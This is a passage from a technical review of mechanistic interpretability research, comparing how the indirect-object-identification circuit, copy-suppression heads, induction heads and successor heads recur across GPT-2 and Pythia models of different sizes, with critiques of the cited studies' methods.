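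Ablating all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by a surprisingly small 5%, because later heads compensated. The circuit includes these later heads as backup heads for that reason. Anyone who tests a name mover in another model by ablation alone could easily conclude that it does nothing.

The circuit covers how information moves between words, but the MLPs' contribution also remains unexplained. Removing the first MLP reverses the sign of the logit difference. Removing any other single MLP does little harm, but removing all the later ones together lowers the difference to −1.1.

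### Prompts on which the algorithm should fail

Wang and colleagues summarise the circuit as a three-step algorithm that a person might use: list the names, remove any repeated name and output the one that remains. If both names occur twice, no name remains. They tested this case by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the second mention of "John". The logit difference fell to 1.23, and GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% on the original prompts. An extra mention of "John" in the same place did not reduce performance, so the longer text was not the cause.

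This supports the idea that the model relies on repetition. It also counts against the algorithm as stated. A model that removed both names would have to guess and would be right about half the time, but GPT-2 small was right in more than three-quarters of cases.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani et al., 2024) starts from this discrepancy. Its example adds "Mary was happy" to the usual prompt, just before the second "John", and GPT-2 small still completes it correctly with about 89% confidence. Nainani and colleagues tested the published circuit on prompts that mention the indirect object two or three times and found that it works surprisingly well on them.

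Part of that success may come from how researchers isolate a circuit. Wang and colleagues define theirs as heads at particular positions, and keep the duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John". They replace everything else with averages, so no head can detect that the second "Mary" is a repeat, and the circuit avoids only "John" and answers correctly. Nainani and colleagues call this kind of by-product of ablation S2 hacking ("S2" is the second mention of the subject). In the full model, the duplicate-token heads are active at every position, and Wang and colleagues saw the S-inhibition heads attend to the extra "Mary" as well as to "John". The isolated circuit can therefore get the right answer for a different reason than the full model does.

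When Nainani and colleagues traced the circuits for the altered prompts, they found that the model reused the original heads, with some extra connections into them, which suggests that the heads' roles are stable. But the three-step algorithm probably describes only what the heads do on one sentence pattern. A larger model could match GPT-2 small on that pattern and still differ from it on prompts with more repetition.

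GPT-2 small sometimes fails even on the standard pattern. The forum post *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* tested the model on all of the roughly 9 million prompts that fit the subject-first version of the original templates. The model gave the subject a higher probability than the indirect object in 1.348% of them, about twice the error rate in Wang and colleagues' sample, which also included prompts with the names in the other order.

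### Three rounds of patching in GPT-2 medium

Wang and colleagues did a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium. As in the small model, only a few heads acted directly on the output, but not all of them attended to the two names. The researchers took this as a sign of more complex behaviour and did not investigate further.

Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small was too poor at Colored Objects, the task they wanted to compare with IOI. In Colored Objects, the prompt describes three objects of different colours and the model has to give the colour of one. GPT-2 medium got it right 49.6% of the time, and it ranked the right name above the wrong one on all 1,000 of their IOI prompts. They then repeated the IOI analysis on the larger model, in three rounds of path patching.

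In the first round, they patched each head's direct connection to the logits at the last token. The heads with the largest effects included name movers 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15. These heads attend mainly to the correct name, and the more they attend to it, the more strongly they write it to the output. But the most important head was 19.1, which lowers the score of the name it attends to.

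The second round tested which heads affect where the name movers attend. Merullo and colleagues patched the connections from earlier heads to the queries of five name movers (those above, with 14.14 replacing 18.5). Using other subsets of name movers made no noticeable difference. They found three S-inhibition heads, 12.3, 13.4, and a third that the paper labels inconsistently. It is 13.14 in the description of this round and the caption of the main results, but 13.13 in the plots of the heads' attention and the list of heads in a later experiment. Both are valid head numbers in GPT-2 medium. The plot titles are perhaps more trustworthy, since code usually generates them from the head being plotted, but patching both would be safer for anyone building on the result.

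In the third round, Merullo and colleagues patched the connections into the values of the S-inhibition heads, which determine what those heads write. The heads with the largest effects were duplicate-token and induction heads. A separate test on random repeated sequences confirmed these roles. Induction heads 6.15, 7.2 and 9.9 are among those that matter for both IOI and Colored Objects.

Merullo and colleagues conclude that all the components of the small model's circuit are active in the larger one. Their three rounds support this for five of the seven roles, if head 19.1 counts as a negative name mover. They don't report ablating the name movers, which is how backup heads are found, or any round that would find previous-token heads. The two prompts in their example differ only at the second mention of the subject, so a previous-token head at the word after the first "Robert" (their equivalent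 of "John") has the same output on both, and patching it changes nothing. GPT-2 medium very likely has previous-token heads, because induction heads depend on them, but this experiment doesn't show which ones take part in IOI.

They also don't report a faithfulness test of the whole circuit, which would mean running GPT-2 medium with everything except the listed heads ablated. There is therefore no figure to compare with the 87% for GPT-2 small. Each round identifies important connections one at a time, which leaves open how much of the task the heads perform together.

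The strongest evidence that the parts work as described comes from an intervention on Colored Objects. On that task the S-inhibition heads attend to all the colours, including the right one, and so provide no useful signal to the name movers. Merullo and colleagues forced the three S-inhibition heads to split their attention between the two wrong colours, and accuracy rose from 49.6% to 81.5%. When they forced head 19.1 to attend to the wrong colours too, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. The name movers, which move colours on this task, gave the wrong colours 8.7 percentage points less attention on average. Head 19.1 can't have caused that shift in the movers of earlier layers, because information only flows forward. The S-inhibition heads therefore do affect the name movers in GPT-2 medium, and they do so for words other than names. But the experiment used artificial attention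 patterns on another task, so it can't replace a faithfulness test on IOI.

### Relative depth

The table shows where each role occurs in the two models. Depth is the number of layers up to and including the head's layer, divided by the total number of layers, so layer 9 of GPT-2 small (counting from 0) is at 10/12, or 83%.

| Role | Heads in GPT-2 small | Depth | Heads in GPT-2 medium | Depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
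| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 50–58% | 6.15, 7.2, 9.9 | 29–42% |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 67–75% | 12.3, 13.4, 13.13 or 13.14 | 54–58% |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 83–92% | 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5, 19.15 | 67–83% |
| Negative | 10.7, 11.10 | 92–100% | 19.1 | 83% |

The steps occur in the same order in both models, as they almost have to if each role depends on the one before. But every step comes relatively earlier in GPT-2 medium, where the average relative depth is 17 percentage points lower for the induction heads, 14 for the S-inhibition heads and 11 for the name movers. The last name mover is followed by one layer in GPT-2 small and four in GPT-2 medium.

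One layer of GPT-2 small is 8% of its depth, so the name movers' shift is only slightly more than one of its layers. The three shifts are also not independent, since an earlier induction step lets the steps after it happen earlier too. One training run of each model is too little evidence to attribute the shifts to size. The result rules out a fixed rule such as "name movers are five-sixths of the way through the model". A search of GPT-2 medium restricted to that depth would have found only the last of its five name movers.

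### Is head 19.1 a negative name mover?

The two circuits differ most in their negative heads. In GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to "Mary", the right answer, and lower its logit. In GPT-2 medium, head 19.1 attends to the second "John", the wrong answer, and lowers its logit. Merullo and colleagues use the same name for both and suggest that the larger model has a more sophisticated version. Whether the heads play the same role in both models depends on what those in GPT-2 small are for.

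*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text as well as on IOI. According to the paper, the head's main role is copy suppression. For example, in "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict a second "love". The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's score, which helps the model predict "war". On IOI, the name movers predict "Mary", so 10.7 attends to "Mary" and suppresses it in the same way, which hurts performance because "Mary" is the correct answer.

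They tested the account on the head's weights. First, they gave the head a query corresponding to a prediction of each token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the head attended most to the predicted token itself. Second, they checked what the head writes when it attends to a token. For 84.70% of tokens, that token was among the ten whose scores fell the most. Finally, they removed everything from the head's output that copy suppression doesn't explain, and what remained accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. That last figure somewhat overstates how well copy suppression explains the head. The two halves of the procedure, applied separately, also preserved more than half the effect of many other heads, and a stricter version, which let only the predicted words determine where 10.7 attends, preserved 25% of its effect, or 61% after adjustments.

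The account also explains an oddity in Wang and colleagues' minimality results. Removing 11.10 from the circuit raises the logit difference from 3.10 to 3.13, and removing 10.7 raises it to 3.27, but removing both raises it to 4.07. Head 10.7 runs first and leaves 11.10 little to suppress, so removing 11.10 alone changes little. Without 10.7, the prediction of "Mary" is stronger when it reaches 11.10, and 11.10 suppresses it more. The same mechanism partly explains why the model compensates for ablated name movers. Ablating them weakens the prediction of "Mary", so the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to this effect.

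Could 19.1 be a copy-suppression head that happens to meet a different prediction? It would be, if some part of GPT-2 medium predicted "John" before layer 19 and 19.1 reacted to that. The evidence points the other way:

- Several name movers run before layer 19 and promote the right name, so a copy-suppression head in layer 19 ought to attend to that name.
- In GPT-2 small, name movers 9.6 and 9.9 contribute most to 10.7's preference for "Mary". Merullo and colleagues patched the queries of 19.1 and found that it depends mainly on 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9, none of which they list as name movers.
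- On Colored Objects, GPT-2 medium always predicts one of the colours in the text. That is a good occasion for copy suppression, yet 19.1 spends most of its attention on the first token of the prompt and typically less than 5% on the colours.

McDougall and colleagues ran their attention test on every head in GPT-2 medium, and the two heads that stood out were both among the three most negative heads on IOI. Head 19.1 lowers "John", which raises the logit difference, so it can't be one of these negative heads unless the two groups' prompts made it behave differently. GPT-2 medium therefore seems to have counterparts of 10.7 that Merullo and colleagues did not list, probably because they were looking for heads whose removal hurts the task. Copy suppression also appears, more weakly, in Pythia.

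On this reading, the negative name mover recurs in GPT-2 medium, but in other heads, and 19.1 has a second role that nobody has reported in GPT-2 small. Heads 19.1 and 10.7 have the same effect on whatever they attend to. When Merullo and colleagues forced 19.1 alone to attend to the wrong colours, accuracy on Colored Objects rose to 78.1%, as expected if the head suppresses any token it attends to. But the two heads attend to different names for different reasons, and disabling them has opposite effects on IOI.

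The case for two roles is still incomplete. Merullo and colleagues found no obvious pattern in what heads 16.0 and 18.2 attend to, and they say only that 18.9 tends to attend to colour words, which don't occur in IOI prompts. If one of these three heads promotes "John", copy suppression would again be a possible explanation. Checking this only requires reading off the names that GPT-2 medium favours just before layer 19.

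Merullo and colleagues suggest that the larger model's ability to direct the two kinds of mover to different names may result from scale. But the comparison uses only one trained copy of each model, so the difference could as easily be an accident of training. Retraining might produce a GPT-2 medium without a head that does this, or a GPT-2 small with one.

### GPT-2 large and XL

There appears to be no published head-by-head account of the IOI circuit in the two largest GPT-2 models. The closest is an appendix by Merullo and colleagues, which covers only the first round, from each head to the logits, and lists the ten most important heads for each task.

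In GPT-2 large, five of the ten IOI heads appear in the list for Colored Objects, and all five are name movers (21.8, 22.0, 23.13, 26.14 and 27.17). In GPT-2 XL the two lists share no heads. Merullo and colleagues therefore checked how the IOI heads behave on Colored Objects, and found that 35.17, 36.17, 38.12 and 39.4 act as movers on both tasks and 39.9 as a negative mover. They do not report which of the two names 39.9 lowers, so it is unclear whether 19.1 has a counterpart in GPT-2 XL.

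The last step of the circuit thus seems to exist at all four sizes, but its depth follows no steady trend. The name movers listed for each model have an average depth of 86% in GPT-2 small, 75% in medium, 69% in large and 79% in XL. Without the second and third rounds, it is unclear whether the name movers in GPT-2 large and XL rely on S-inhibition heads to pick out the right name or whether those models do so in some other way.

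## The same steps in Pythia models from 160M to 2.8B parameters

The published evidence on IOI in GPT-2 large and XL covers only the last step of the circuit. In Pythia, Tigges and colleagues tested three successive steps at several model sizes and concluded that the models use much the same algorithm. They first worked out how the fully trained Pythia-160M solves the task, then reduced that account to three measures and computed them for larger models and earlier checkpoints.

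### Models and prompts

They used 70 IOI prompts made with the generator from the GPT-2 small study. Larger sets did not give significantly better results, and 70 prompts fitted more easily into GPU memory. They did not include every model in every analysis:

| Analysis | Sizes | Why other sizes are missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour (the logit difference over training) | 70M to 12B | |
| Circuits (which heads and MLPs matter) | 70M to 2.8B | 6.9B and 12B would have cost too much computation |
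| Algorithm (the three steps) | 160M to 2.8B | 70M does not learn the task; 6.9B and 12B would have cost too much computation |

Pythia-1B seems to be missing throughout. In the workshop version of the paper, Tigges and colleagues plot seven sizes without it. The algorithm test therefore probably covers four models: 160M, 410M, 1.4B and 2.8B. They computed the measures at every checkpoint for Pythia-160M and at about a third of the checkpoints for the larger models, starting in each model once every type of head had appeared in the circuit.

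All the models except Pythia-70M perform about equally on the task by the end of training, so the comparison of their internals is between models with similar behaviour.

### Assigning roles to heads

The circuit in Pythia-160M resembles the one in GPT-2 small. Induction heads feed S-inhibition heads, which steer name movers. Copy-suppression heads also act directly on the output, but they don't depend on the S-inhibition heads.

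To decide which heads have which role, Tigges and colleagues combined path patching with tests of each role. As a general rule, they counted a head only if it scored above 10% on the test for its role and the logit difference fell when they ablated it. The details differ by role:

- A name mover needs a copy score above 10%, which means passing the top-five copying test from the GPT-2 small study in more than 10% of cases.
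- A copy-suppression head qualifies if copy suppression accounts for more than 10% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.
- For S-inhibition heads, they ablated the positional information in the head's output and kept the information about the name itself. The logit difference had to fall, and the name movers had to attend less to "Mary" and more to "John".
- For induction and duplicate-token heads, the appendix gives a looser rule. The head's score had to be above average, and the researchers then checked its attention pattern by hand.

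The threshold for name movers is low. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues measured copy scores above 95% for all three name movers and below 20% for an average head, so a head with no special tendency to copy names might pass at 10%. The patching results reduce the effect of such false positives, because a head that passes the role test but has no effect adds nothing to the measures.

The S-inhibition test is based on a result from GPT-2 small, where the signal to the name movers is mostly about position. A Pythia head that steered name movers by the name alone would fail the test. We therefore can't treat the positional signal in Pythia as an independent finding, although the test shows that heads with such a signal exist in the larger models too.

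### How the three measures work

Each measure is the share of the influence on one step that comes from heads with a known role:

`share = (sum of |effect| over heads with a known role) / (sum of |effect| over all heads)`

The effect is always a change in the logit difference, but the patched route depends on the step:

| Step | Patched route | Known roles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the answer | From a head directly to the logits | Name mover, copy suppression |
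| Steering the name movers | From a head through the name movers | S-inhibition |
| Detecting the repeat | From a head through the S-inhibition heads | Induction, duplicate-token |

Here is an example with invented numbers for the step that writes the answer. Suppose that only five heads have any direct effect on the logits:

| Head | Role | Change in logit difference when patched |
| --- | --- | --- |
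| A | Name mover | −1.2 |
| B | Name mover | −0.6 |
| C | Copy suppression | −0.3 |
| D | None found | −0.4 |
| E | None found | +0.5 |

The heads with a known role add up to 2.1 and all five heads to 3.0, so the share is 70%.

Tigges and colleagues describe their plots of these shares as the percentage of IOI performance explained, which isn't quite right, because the measure ignores signs. In the example, patching the three heads with known roles lowers the logit difference by 2.1, but the effects of all five heads add up to a drop of 2.0, so the share would be 105% if signs were kept. "Share of influence" is a safer description than "share of performance". They also don't make clear how they treated heads that work against the right answer. In the main text, they include only heads whose ablation lowers the logit difference, but the appendix lists negative name movers among the classified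 heads.

The measure also depends on how many heads a model has. Suppose every other head in the example shifts the logit difference by a meaningless 0.001, which is plausible with 70 prompts. The share then falls from 70% to 67% in Pythia-160M, which has 139 other heads, and to 52% in Pythia-2.8B, which has 1,019, even though the circuit is the same. A somewhat lower share in a larger model would therefore not be good evidence of a different algorithm. This bias mostly works against Tigges and colleagues' conclusion, which makes high shares in the larger models more convincing.

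### Results and differences between sizes

The shares are generally above 50%, and are above 70% for the heads that write the answer. After the circuit has formed, the shares stay roughly level in every model, even as individual heads gain and lose roles. Tigges and colleagues found name movers, copy-suppression heads and S-inhibition heads in all the models they tested.

They also report that the circuit in Pythia-160M does not involve duplicate-token heads, while the circuits in the larger models do. (The paper is inconsistent on this point, because its general description of the Pythia-160M circuit mentions duplicate-token heads.) An induction head can also signal that a name is a repeat, so Pythia-160M can complete the step without duplicate-token heads. If the difference is real, the larger models have a second way to detect repeated names. With one training run per size, though, the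 difference could come from random variation between runs.

The other difference between Pythia and GPT-2 small is in copy suppression. In Pythia, copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John", which helps, whereas in GPT-2 small they lower the score of "Mary". Tigges and colleagues attribute this to the heads' input. Both names already have high scores when the signal reaches these heads, which then lower the score of the name that occurs more often. On this account, the heads do the same thing in both families and only their input differs. GPT-2 medium's head 19.1 also lowers the score of the repeated name, although the evidence suggests this is not copy suppression.

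It is hard to tell how strong copy suppression is in Pythia-160M, the smallest model. In the workshop version, the scale for its copy-suppression heads goes up to only about 0.006, while the scale on the plot comparing model sizes goes up to about 0.4. If both plots show the same score as a proportion, no head in Pythia-160M comes near the 10% threshold.

### From high shares to a shared algorithm

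Even if heads with the same roles have most of the influence on each step at every size, we need several further premises to conclude that all the models run the same algorithm. Some of these premises are better supported than others.

The conclusion that the same steps recur assumes that the classification would have revealed an unfamiliar mechanism. The researchers looked only for roles already known from GPT-2, so they could not have identified a new kind of head in Pythia-2.8B. Tigges and colleagues reply that an unknown head would still count in the denominator, so the share would drop if such heads took over a step. They saw no such drop. This is a good test because it could have gone against them, but a baseline would make it more informative. With thresholds this low, some heads will pass for a role by chance, and the paper doesn't report how high the share would be if the labels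 meant nothing. The risk is greatest for the step that detects the repeat, where a head needs only an above-average score and a visual check.

The conclusion also depends on the unexplained part of each step containing nothing important. If the share is 50%, half of the influence on that step comes from heads without a known role. Multiplying shares of 70%, 50% and 50% would leave only 17.5% of the influence running through known roles in all three steps. This is a rough estimate, because the shares ignore signs and so can't strictly be multiplied. The true figure is probably higher, since those percentages are near the bottom of the reported range. The remaining heads might be weaker versions of the same roles that fell below the thresholds, or they might do something different at each model size.

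A weaker assumption is that models with equal shares divide the work among their heads in the same way. The measure for the step that writes the answer pools name movers with copy-suppression heads. Suppose that name movers account for 60% of the influence and copy suppression for 10% in one model, and that these figures are reversed in another. Both models would score 70%, but the first would mostly select "Mary" with the help of S-inhibition heads, while the second would mostly suppress "John" without needing them. This problem does arise with Pythia-160M, which lacks duplicate-token heads. The measure for detecting the repeat pools those heads with induction heads, so it can stay high even if a model has only one of the two types. Tigges and colleagues noticed the difference only because they also looked at individual heads. Measuring each role's share separately would largely fix this.

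The three steps also cover only part of the circuit. None of the Pythia measures covers the previous-token heads, and patching with these altered prompts would miss them for the same reason as in GPT-2 medium. The measures also leave out MLPs, except as part of the route between heads. Two models could therefore have high shares on all three measures and still differ in their earliest steps or in what their MLPs contribute.

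Tigges and colleagues are cautious about extending the result beyond IOI in Pythia. They chose tasks that small models can do, and they think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution, would show different trends. They also can't tell whether the consistency is peculiar to Pythia, because all Pythia sizes share an architecture and a training setup. They call for tests on other tasks and other model families.

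The agreement between sizes is still useful evidence because models of different sizes start from different random weights, so these roles are unlikely to have appeared by luck in one run. The evidence supports the claim that name movers, copy-suppression heads and S-inhibition heads recur from 160M to 2.8B parameters and account for much of the influence on the steps they belong to. The evidence that the models combine these heads in the same way is weaker.

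### A contrary result at one billion parameters

Xu (June 2026) argues in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* that the type of attention pattern responsible for IOI differs between models. The study covers Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and OLMoE-1B-7B. The two OLMo models were trained on different text than Pythia-1B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

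Where Tigges and colleagues isolated connections between heads, Xu removed whole groups of heads:

1. Choose heads by where they attend. The previous-token and induction groups contain heads that attend to the relevant token at least 100 or 50 times as much as a uniform spread of attention would give. The name-mover group contains the five heads that, from the end of the prompt, most favour the right name over the repeated one. The S-inhibition group contains five heads that favour the repeated name.
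2. Ablate the whole group by replacing each head's output with its average over the prompts.
3. Measure how often the right name is the model's top choice among all the tokens in its vocabulary.
4. Compare the result with that of ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers.

The test used 500 prompts, half with each order of names. Before any ablation, Pythia-1B's top choice was the right name on 90.4% of the prompts, and the model gave that name a higher score than the repeated one on 99.8%. The table shows how many percentage points the accuracy changed after each ablation:

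| Ablated group | Pythia-1B | OLMo-1B | OLMoE-1B-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The most damaging group is the previous-token heads in Pythia-1B, the S-inhibition heads in OLMo, and the name movers in OLMoE.

In Pythia-1B, ablating the name-mover group improved accuracy slightly. Xu infers that earlier heads have already computed the answer and that the name-mover pattern only reflects it. But when Xu ablated the name-mover and S-inhibition groups together, accuracy fell by 53 points, to 37.6%, and the logit difference went from +4.00 to −0.47, which means the model slightly favored the wrong name. Xu interprets this as evidence of a second, later pathway alongside the one through the previous-token heads.

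The choice of metric also affects which heads appear to matter. In OLMoE, ablating the S-inhibition group left accuracy almost unchanged but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so measuring only accuracy would have made these heads appear to do nothing.

### How far the two studies conflict

The two studies probably have no model in common. Xu tested only one Pythia size, so the contrast in Xu's results is between model families and doesn't contradict a claim about sizes within Pythia. Tigges and colleagues had said that they could not claim the same for other families. Sun and Toneva's comparison suggests the same pattern, since the Pythia models scored as close to one another and far from GPT-2.

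The results on Pythia-1B could still conflict with the account of the other Pythia sizes, mainly because ablating its name movers did no harm. But the name movers in GPT-2 small might also look unimportant by Xu's test, because other heads compensate when they are ablated. Xu's screen also selects heads by where they attend, without checking what they write. A head that attends to "Mary" but lowers the score for that name would still count as a name mover, and ablating it would improve the model's performance.

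The S-inhibition group has a similar problem, and in this case it makes the two studies' results more compatible. Xu puts a head in this group if it attends from the end of the prompt to the repeated name. The copy-suppression heads that Tigges and colleagues describe in Pythia also do this, and they lower the repeated name's score directly. The 33-point drop in Pythia-1B may therefore come from S-inhibition heads, copy-suppression heads or both. Either way, the drop shows that late heads that attend to the repeated name matter, as we would expect from the account of the other Pythia sizes. The reversal after the joint ablation also fits that account, because removing ten late heads shouldn't reverse the model's preference if they only reflected an answer that earlier heads had already determined.

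The large effect of previous-token heads is harder to explain. It doesn't contradict the three measures, since none of them covers this role, and previous-token heads are also part of the circuit in GPT-2 small. But they matter there because induction heads use their output, and ablating the induction group in Pythia-1B caused a drop of only one point. That group may have been too small. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, a companion paper on the method, Xu (2026) found three induction heads in Pythia-1B at the same threshold, but had to ablate eleven heads to remove all of the model's ability to continue repeated random sequences. The other eight could have continued to support IOI. Alternatively, the previous-token heads may support IOI without relying on induction heads, which would be a real difference from GPT-2 small.

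There are also reasons not to take the 82-point drop as the size of their contribution to the task:

- The ablation removes the heads at every position in the prompt. In the companion paper, ablating eight previous-token heads also wiped out induction in Pythia-1B, so the damage is broad.
- For this ablation, Xu gives the change in accuracy but not in logit difference. The model may have stopped predicting names at all, or it may have picked the wrong one. Only the second would be a failure specific to IOI.
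- Xu's table of ten-draw random controls covers the name-mover and S-inhibition groups, but not the previous-token group. Single draws can be misleading in this model. In one induction experiment in the companion paper, Xu found that ablating a random set of heads raised accuracy from 4% to 36%, while eight other draws averaged 8%.

Xu's design most needs a check on a model whose circuit is already known. Xu could run the four group ablations on OpenAI's GPT-2 small, which prefers the right name in IOI 99.3% of the time. Xu rules out GPT-2 because the 124M model fails at IOI, preferring the right name only 57% of the time, but that model is the companion paper's "GPT-2 124M". It has the same size and architecture as OpenAI's model and was trained separately, on another web dataset with the nanoGPT code. If ablating the name-mover group made little difference in OpenAI's model too, the Pythia-1B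 result would more likely reflect the test's limits than how Pythia-1B works.

Xu also notes that each model is a single training run, so nobody knows whether a retrained Pythia-1B would again depend most on previous-token heads. Even without retraining, researchers could apply the three measures to Pythia-1B and the group ablations to the 410M, 1.4B and 2.8B models. If the previous-token heads were just as important in those three, a step that Tigges and colleagues did not measure would explain the disagreement within Pythia.

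## Induction, greater-than and other tasks across sizes

IOI is the best-studied task, but a general claim about circuits also needs evidence from other tasks. The studies in this section cover other tasks and, in some cases, additional model sizes, though each tests less of the mechanism than the IOI work did. The last column of the table is a rough grade.

| Task | GPT-2 and Pythia models | Basis for comparison | Evidence for a shared mechanism |
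| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Induction | Pythia-70M to 1.4B | Circuits, attention patterns, weights | Strong from 160M up |
| Next item in a series | Both families, 31M to 12B parameters | What single heads write | Strong for the role, weak for its use |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B | Faithfulness scores | Very weak |
| Retrieval from a text | GPT-2 small to Pythia-12B | Order of steps by layer | Strong for the order, weak for the heads |
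| Syllogisms | All four GPT-2 sizes, Pythia-70M to 1B | Effects of patching | Moderate, from GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M up |

### The induction mechanism

An induction head can't complete the pattern A B … A alone, because nothing in B's own token vector identifies the token before it. The mechanism needs two heads in different layers:

1. At B, a previous-token head attends to A and records in the residual stream that the preceding token was A.
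2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second A forms a query that looks for a position preceded by A.
3. The induction head computes its key at B from the residual stream, which now includes the record from step 1. Query and key match, so the head attends to B.
4. The head copies B to the output.

Catherine Olsson and others at Anthropic (2022) argued that induction heads account for much of a model's ability to learn from its context. They had causal evidence for small models without MLPs, but only correlational evidence for larger models with MLPs. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) summarises the finding for larger models as heads with similar attention patterns. Attention patterns show where a head reads, but not whether the model depends on that head.

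Two results described earlier each cover part of the induction mechanism in Pythia. Trott found previous-token heads at all four sizes from 14M to 410M. Xu eliminated induction in Pythia-1B by ablating eight previous-token heads, which is causal evidence that the induction step depends on the previous-token step, though only at one size.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of induction in Pythia. It examines whether a model uses different circuits to copy common and rare words. Each prompt contains five prefix tokens, a target, ten unrelated tokens and the same five prefix tokens again, after which the model should predict the target. All the tokens in a prompt come from the same frequency band, defined by how often they occur in the Pile. The four bands contain 703 lowercase words each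 and are matched for word length. A control condition instead samples from all four in proportion to frequency.

They searched for circuits with ACDC, which starts from the whole graph and tests one edge at a time. It replaces the signal on the edge with its value on an altered prompt, and deletes the edge if the model's output probabilities barely change. Here, the altered prompt has random tokens in place of the second prefix. They ran three searches for each of the five conditions in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits.

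The models rely on these circuits to perform the task. In the four larger models, every circuit recovers at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest of the model running reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to no more than 0.44% in the other six. Pythia-70M is a poor test case because the full model copies only 30% to 67% of the targets, depending on the band, whereas the larger models copy at least 92.9%.

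| Model | Edges kept | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy kept by edges common to all conditions | Transfer of band-specific edges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% | 97% |

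Overlap is the number of edges that two circuits share, divided by the number that occur in either. Two circuits from the same band overlap slightly more than two from different bands, and the difference is statistically reliable in every model. Someone who looked only at the edges could conclude that Pythia has partly separate machinery for rare and common words. But even two searches on the same band in Pythia-1.4B share only 38.5% of their edges. (Two random sets of that size would share about 1.4%, so the searches do find something stable.)

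To test for specialisation, the researchers took the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges found for only one band, and measured how much the accuracy rose on every band:

`transfer = average gain on the other bands / gain on the edges' own band`

Transfer would be near zero for edges that serve only one band and 100% for edges that help all bands equally. The measured values are 81% to 97%. Band-specific edges are also unstable, since about 90% appear in only one of the three searches.

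The edges common to all five conditions are not enough to do the task well, especially in Pythia-1.4B, where they keep only 14% of the circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges that occur in three or four of them closes at least 99% of the gap in models with 160M or more parameters. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the model has many interchangeable routes for one computation, and that each search picks a slightly different set.

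The main objection to a negative result like this is that the tests might miss real differences. To check, the researchers trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from memory, and confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for each rule. The same pipeline detected the difference in all six. In a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, where the model chooses between "is" and "are", the circuits also differed in their edges but transferred across bands.

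When the researchers replaced disabled signals with averages instead of their values on an altered prompt, transfer in Pythia-1.4B fell to 66%. The advantage on the edges' own band was still not statistically significant, but 66% is weaker evidence against specialisation than the 97% is. Each band also contains hundreds of words, so a head that served only a few of them could easily go undetected.

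### Previous-token and induction heads in the shared core

Bayat Makou and colleagues also used attention patterns to assign roles to heads, then checked which kinds belong to the shared core. The odds of being in the core were 3.7 to 14.4 times as high for previous-token heads as for other heads. Heads that mostly attend to the start of the text, and so contribute nothing to copying, were rarer in the core than expected.

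Whether induction heads are significantly over-represented in the core depends partly on how they are defined. With a general induction score, the over-representation is significant only in the three largest models. Seven of the eight induction heads in Pythia-410M belong to the core, as do all of those in Pythia-1B. If induction heads are instead defined as heads that attend from the last position to the target itself, the over-representation is significant at every size above 70M, and all 25 such heads in Pythia-1.4B belong to the core. The model weights also support this, since these heads read more strongly from earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers do, as step 3 of the mechanism requires.

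The heads' role labels are correlational because they are based on attention patterns. But the circuits come from interventions, and the heads that recur in them are the ones with the expected attention patterns. Induction is therefore the best-supported case outside IOI, at least from Pythia-160M to Pythia-1.4B. Pythia-70M may use the same mechanism badly, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

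If two searches in one trained model can disagree on most of their edges, finding different edges in models of different sizes is no evidence that their mechanisms differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the drop from 71% to 14% in the table to a growing number of redundant routes, so it need not mean that larger models specialise more.

Faithfulness scores can also make a circuit in a larger model look much more complete than it is. Many studies keep all outgoing connections of the circuit's components when scoring it, including those the search rejected. This raises the measured accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and 85 points in Pythia-1.4B.

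### Successor heads from 31 million to 12 billion parameters

Gould and colleagues use only the model's weights to test whether a head is a successor head. For "Monday", they pass the token's vector through the first MLP, apply the part of the head that determines what it writes, and convert the result into scores for output tokens. The head passes if "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day. Its successor score is the share of tokens on which it passes, and it counts as a successor head if it passes on more than half.

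The list covers eight kinds of series: numerals up to 200, number words, ordinals such as "first", days, months, abbreviated days, abbreviated months and letters. Numerals make up about two-thirds of it if variant spellings count as one item, so a head that handled only numerals could qualify. As a partial check, Gould and colleagues scored the best heads in GPT-2 XL, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-2 7B on each series separately.

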